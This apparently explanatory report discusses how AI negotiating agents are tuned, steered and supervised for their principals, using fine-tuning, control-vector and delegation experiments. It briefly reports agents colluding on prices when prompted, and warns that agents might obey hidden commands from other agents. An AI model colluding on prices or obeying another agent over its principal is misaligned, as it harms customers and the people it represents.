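Training adjusted the model's parameters to reduce the average squared difference between this target and the actual gap. The model learned only how strongly to favour one letter over the other, given the returns and risks on offer, and no prompt described the desired attitude.

In the earlier choice between portfolio A, which returns 8% with a standard deviation of 15%, and portfolio B, which returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%, B's value exceeds A's by 4 − 755β*. With a β* of 0.0001, the difference is 3.92, and the first model should pick B 98% of the time at the κ of 1 that the researchers chose for it. With a β* of 0.0045, the difference is 0.60, and the second model should pick B 61% of the time at its estimated κ of 0.72.

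On new pairs of portfolios, the tuned models had an estimated β of 0.000087 for the target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for the target of 0.0045. The paper states that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but the standard errors it reports give intervals that narrowly exclude both. The misses are too small to matter in practice, since the larger one shifts the comparison between the two portfolios by less than 0.05 percentage points of return.

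Matching the target gaps didn't remove the position bias by itself. An early version of the nearly risk-neutral model still chose the first option about 57% of the time. The researchers then penalised the model for treating identical portfolios differently and for changing its odds of choosing one portfolio over another when a worse third one appeared. The first option's share fell to 50%. A principal might value this as much as the new β, since it makes her agent harder to influence through the order of a website's offers.

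Both targets are well below 0.0091, the model's default β under the original prompt. The experiment therefore made the model less risk averse in both cases, although the paper calls the second target "more risk averse". Training the model to be more cautious than its default may work just as well, but a principal like the owner with the loan would want that tested.

### Training a model to be selfish or moral

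Fine-tuning can also target how a model treats other people. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on the prisoner's dilemma. In their version of the game, one player moves first and the other responds. Each model learned from 400 examples with different payoffs, and each example worked through the calculation to the best choice under the utility function

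u = (1 − w) × (expected payoff, given beliefs about the other player) + w × (payoff if the other player used the same strategy).

The selfish version had a w of 0. The moral version had a w of 0.5, so it gave half the weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way, a question associated with Immanuel Kant. If two players cooperate, each earns 65 points, while betraying a cooperator earns 90 and leaves the cooperator with 10. Players are equally likely to move first or second, so if first movers always cooperated and second movers always betrayed them, each player would average 50 points, compared with 65 if nobody betrayed. The moral version therefore has a reason to return cooperation even when betrayal would earn more points.

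The researchers first tried to get the same behaviour by describing the agent in the prompt as self-interested or moral. Under both descriptions, GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates and responded too little to the payoffs. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The table shows the percentage of the time each kind of player made each choice. The figures for people come from an earlier study with 112 participants.

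| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Returns cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Gives money back in the trust game | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Accepts an unequal split in the ultimatum game | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

The second row shows what the training was meant to achieve. The other rows show that the selfish version did not fully learn to maximize its payoff. It always cooperated when moving first, even when its stated beliefs implied that betraying would earn it about 50 points on average and cooperating only 28. The researchers suspect that their training examples contained too many games in which cooperating first was the best choice. If so, the model partly learned to give the typical answer instead of calculating the best one.

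The fine-tuned versions did worse in the ultimatum game, which was not part of their training. In one version of the game, accepting an unequal split gave the responder 15 points and rejecting it gave 10. Accepting is better under both utility functions, but the selfish model never accepted and the moral model accepted only 2% of the time. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had accepted 54% of the time. A principal who tuned her agent to be selfish could therefore lose deals that the untuned agent would have made.

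These results look much less precise than Buchanan and Foster's, probably because the test was harder. Buchanan and Foster tested their models by changing only the numbers in the question, whereas Lu and colleagues also changed the game. A real sale differs from any training set at least as much as Lu and colleagues' test differed from theirs.

Some of the training carried over to quite different tasks. In one, two agents repeatedly set prices for competing firms. When the prompt emphasized competition, the selfish version charged the competitive price that theory predicts, the moral version charged less, and the original GPT-4o charged slightly more. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, all three charged more than the competitive price, the original model the most and the moral version the least. A firm that wants the highest profit would therefore choose a different agent than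 a customer who wants a low price.

A principal who just wants a selfish agent may also not need fine-tuning. Without any special training, OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated in the same games.

### Steering a model while it runs

A control vector changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Cook and colleagues built one from pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words. One prompt in a pair called the model "a rationally optimizing agent", for example, and the other called it "a fair and equitable agent". A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers as it processes it, and the difference between the lists for the two prompts represents the difference in meaning. If d is that difference, averaged over many pairs, and h is the model's internal activity at some step, the researchers replaced h with

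h + s × d

while the model answered. A positive s pushed the model towards self-interest, a negative s pushed it towards fairness, and a larger number pushed harder. Zhang and colleagues used a similar method to make Llama more or less generous.

The researchers built the vector from the currency-trading version of the sharing game and applied it to the plain version. Offers that had clustered near half the pot fell considerably towards zero. Gemma 3, which normally gave nothing, moved towards an even split, but only at extreme settings.

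Giving the models a fictional character to play had much less effect on all of them except Gemma 3. The characters mostly changed how the models justified their offers. When Mistral Small 3.1 played Kathleen, an accountant with a graduate degree, it offered 45% of the pot and called this a practical approach in line with its professional values. A principal who describes herself as a tough businesswoman may likewise get an agent that sounds tough but gives away as much as it would have otherwise.

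Control vectors were less reliable in the job search. The researchers built one for patience and another for willingness to take risks. With the risk vector, they could set Phi 4's discount factor across a wide range, up to about 0.85 per day, but Gemma 3 didn't respond to it at any setting. The researchers suggest that some preferences may be spread too widely through a model for one vector to capture. The job search also requires a model to calculate the value of waiting, which is difficult, and pushing the model towards patience doesn't teach it how to do that.

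### What remains untested

The tuned portfolio models answered with a single letter, but an agent that sells a car may write thousands of words before it accepts an offer. Asking the untuned Llama 3.1 (8B) to explain its choice first nearly halved its β. Buchanan and Foster didn't repeat that test on the tuned models, so their new risk attitude might also shift when they reason at length. Rewording the prompt had changed the default β even more, but Buchanan and Foster didn't test the tuned models with other wordings or on decisions other than portfolios.

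It is also unclear how one model could serve many principals. A bank can train a model to its own lending policy, but a company with a million users can't give them all the same β without recreating the problem of shared defaults. Buchanan and Foster's method produces adapters, small files that modify a model when loaded alongside it, so in principle each user could have her own. Training took less than an hour for one target and about two and a half hours for the other. Lu and colleagues' approach suggests a way to avoid training an adapter for each user, because they included the value of w in the prompts for their moral version. A model trained on many values might learn to read the right one from each user's instructions, but they trained theirs on only one.

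Under either approach, the company still doesn't know which number a user needs. Somebody has to learn her preferences from her words or choices, and a mistake in doing so would become part of the model, where she is less likely to notice it than in a written instruction.

### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

The owner of the used car probably can't change the model, since she uses it through another company's app, but she can decide how much of the sale to hand over to it. *Choose Your Agent* tested three ways of dividing the work, with 243 people playing a trading game in groups of three.

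Each player held chips of several colours, which were worth different amounts to different players. Players knew only their own values. They took turns proposing a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two could accept or decline. Over nine turns, a good trader could find swaps that left both sides better off.

Each group played three games, with a different form of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash in each. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could edit or ignore. The coach commented on the player's own plan. The delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't change or veto it. In every game, players could choose on each turn to act without help.

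The table shows how much of the largest possible surplus the groups captured and which form of help participants said they would want if they played again.

| Form of help | Surplus captured (%) | Participants who preferred it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 21 |
| Adviser | 54 | 44 |
| Coach | 56 | 15 |
| Delegate | 62 | 19 |

The delegate's advantage over no help is promising but not firmly established. Its p-value is about 0.03, which rises to 0.10 after correcting for three comparisons. The figure for groups without help also comes from an earlier experiment, though it recruited and paid people in the same way.

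About half of the gain went to players who didn't use the delegate to make offers. They each captured an average of 21.8% of the group's possible surplus, compared with 20.1% for those who used it and 17.9% for players in groups without AI. The researchers think this happened because the delegate proposed larger trades that benefited both sides, so a player could gain from a neighbour's agent. But players chose whether to use the delegate, and those who didn't may have been better traders to begin with.

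The adviser could have recommended the same trades, but players sent its offers unchanged only 71% of the time. The researchers conclude that the edits and rejections filtered out many of the most valuable trades. People tend to prefer modest swaps that look fair, such as one chip for one chip. Players also kept their planned response to somebody else's offer 96% of the time after the coach commented on it, sometimes against its advice.

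However, the game probably understates what people contribute by staying involved. The researchers assigned the value of every chip, so the agent knew everything that mattered about the player's preferences, and an edit could only change the strategy. In a real purchase, an edit might also correct a mistake about what the person wants. In Project Deal, a review by the owner would have stopped the purchase of the second snowboard.

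Participants also had little reason to trust the delegate, because the instructions deliberately didn't mention how well it played. Many of those who preferred the adviser wanted to stay in control. One liked keeping "full control" while getting help when the best strategy became less obvious. If people value control for its own sake, accepting a lower payoff with the adviser isn't necessarily a mistake.

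### Limits and what they cost

A principal can also let the agent act alone within limits. A limit is a partial instruction that rules out some of the worst outcomes but leaves the agent to choose among the rest.

A spending limit caps the loss from a mistake but doesn't prevent the mistake. The agent that bought the second snowboard, for example, stayed within its $100 budget. A limit can also block good purchases. If an agent may spend at most $100 and finds a $110 coat that is worth $150 to its principal, she misses a gain of $40. Raising the limit would allow that purchase along with some bad ones.

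A seller can instead set a reservation price, the lowest price the agent may accept. The used-car owner might set it at $18,000, the amount the dealership would pay. This limit doesn't rule out any buyer who would pay more than that, but it doesn't help the agent choose between a sure $19,500 and a gamble on $21,000.

A higher reservation price can protect her from a weak bargainer, at the cost of some deals. Suppose the most that a buyer would pay is equally likely to be anywhere between $18,000 and $22,000, and the agent never gets more than the reservation price. Her average gain over the dealership's offer is then

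(r − 18,000) × (22,000 − r)/4,000,

where r is the reservation price. It is highest at $20,000, where she gains $1,000 on average but loses half of the buyers, every one of whom would have paid more than the dealership. At $21,000, she loses three quarters of them and gains $750 on average. If her agent bargained well enough to get close to each buyer's maximum, she would do better to set the limit at $18,000. The right limit therefore depends on the agent's skill as well as on her preferences. It also depends on whether the agent treats the limit as a target, as the buyers' agents with ample budgets seemed to do in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

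An approval step lets the agent negotiate but leaves the final decision to the principal. Its main drawback is delay. In the earlier example, asking the owner about the $19,500 offer was worth about $100. But that offer is worth $1,500 more to her than the dealership's, so asking loses her money on average if the chance that the buyer leaves while she decides is above about 7%. She should insist on approving the deal if the buyer is patient, but she might do better to let the agent decide if the buyer has another car to see in ten minutes.

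Requiring approval helps only if the person notices what is wrong. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people accepted about half of the faulty recommendations after answering the assistant's questions. If an agent asks for approval forty times a day, the person will probably start approving without reading.

*Choose Your Agent* suggests, but doesn't test, a "veto window", a short period in which the user can cancel what the agent is about to do. This differs from an approval step when the user doesn't respond. If a car owner is asleep when her agent finds a buyer, an approval step means she loses the buyer, while a veto window means the sale goes through even if she would have refused it. A sensible design could use a veto window for sales that she can easily reverse and an approval step for the rest. It could also require approval only above a certain amount, though the agent would then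 need a limit on its total spending as well, to prevent it from making many small purchases.

### What developers want from a representative

Companies that build agents have to set some defaults for all their users. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate for people. According to Colliander, who summarizes the report, two people familiar with the matter said the company wanted to understand how lawyers push for their client while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The negotiations it has in mind include haggling over goods, customer service disputes and job offers.

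凤凰网 also reports that Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another, and that the company declined to comment. The details come from unnamed sources and describe ideas under discussion, which may never become part of a product.

One idea is for the user to sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. This could make it easier to establish later whether the agent exceeded its authority. It could also make the user think about questions that a one-line prompt skips, such as whether the agent may bluff. But the document would still be an incomplete instruction, and people often sign documents without reading them closely. A standard form written by the developer would also include the developer's defaults.

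Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check back with its principal during a negotiation. The calculation for the car suggests that no single frequency will suit everyone, because how much harm a delay does depends on how patient the other side is.

A third issue was how to make an agent suspicious enough of other agents without making it "paranoid". Too little suspicion may lead an agent to reveal its principal's budget or obey a hidden command, and too much may lead it to reject a genuine offer. The right amount depends on how many of the agents it meets are dishonest, which may change quickly once agents are common.

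Colliander also describes how Anthropic's researchers compare agents with human brokers. American stockbrokers have to seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that AI agents may need a similar certification, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Unlike a licensing exam, which can check general skill once, that test would have to be repeated for every new client.

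The companies' published principles are more general. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to help the people it works with or on behalf of, as well as society, while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. In its overview of the document, Anthropic lists Claude's "principals" as the company itself, the businesses that build products on its models, and the users of those products. Someone on the other side of a negotiation isn't on that list but is still a member of society, and the rule against deception has no exception there for opponents.

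OpenAI puts more weight on whose instructions count. According to its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The models should follow a "chain of command" made up of the Model Spec (OpenAI's description of how its models should behave) and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company argues that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Other people still count to some extent, since the October 2025 version of the Model Spec includes the aim of preventing serious harm to users "or others" (OpenAI, 2025).

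### Whose interests should count?

Both companies' principles would probably stop an agent from forging a car's service history. It is much harder to say whether an honest agent should ever accept less for its principal so that the other side gets more.

OpenAI's argument about moral questions supports an agent that works only for its principal. If a seller's agent gives a buyer a discount because it considers the price unfair, it imposes a view of fairness that the seller never chose, and she pays for it. The agent also knows little about the buyer, who may be poorer than the seller or much richer. If agents are known to be sympathetic, buyers have a reason to pretend to be poor. In many negotiations, the buyer will have his own agent to look after his interests.

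The person on the other side of a deal may have a much weaker agent. In Project Deal, using a stronger model shifted money from one employee to another but created little value. A developer that tells every agent to bargain as hard as it can would therefore favour whoever can afford the best one. Some people affected by a deal have no agent at all, like the customers of the two competing firms in Lu and colleagues' pricing experiment.

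Considering the other side may also disadvantage the principal very little. Colliander reports that in Anthropic's book exchange, half of the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from the company's cheapest model to a stronger one made six times as much difference. The concessions in that market therefore came at least partly from instructions rather than from the model's own defaults. The disadvantage could be larger elsewhere, because colleagues swapping books have less to fight over than strangers selling a car.

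The car shows how even a little concern for the other side can change a decision. Suppose the agent values each dollar that the buyer gains at v dollars for the owner. At $19,500, the owner gains $1,500 and the buyer $2,500, so accepting is worth 1,500 + 2,500v. Holding out has a 60% chance of giving the owner $3,000 and the buyer $1,000, and otherwise the buyer leaves and she sells to the dealership. That is worth 1,800 + 600v. The agent accepts the $19,500 if

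1,500 + 2,500v > 1,800 + 600v,

which is true when v is above about 0.16. Valuing the buyer's dollar at just 16 cents is therefore enough to make the agent stop holding out. A dealer who sells fifty cars a year would lose $15,000 on average from this. The owner with the loan would lose nothing, because she wants the sure money anyway, and an owner selling to her neighbour's son might set v even higher.

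A mandate could let each principal roughly choose v by stating whether the agent should be as tough as honesty allows or look for a deal that both sides would consider fair. The developer would then have to set only the default for people who don't choose and the limits that nobody may remove. But a principal's best choice depends on what others choose. If both agents avoid risky demands, fewer deals fail and both principals can gain, but if only one agent does, its principal may get a worse price. A shared norm could help, provided an agent can tell whether the other agent follows it.
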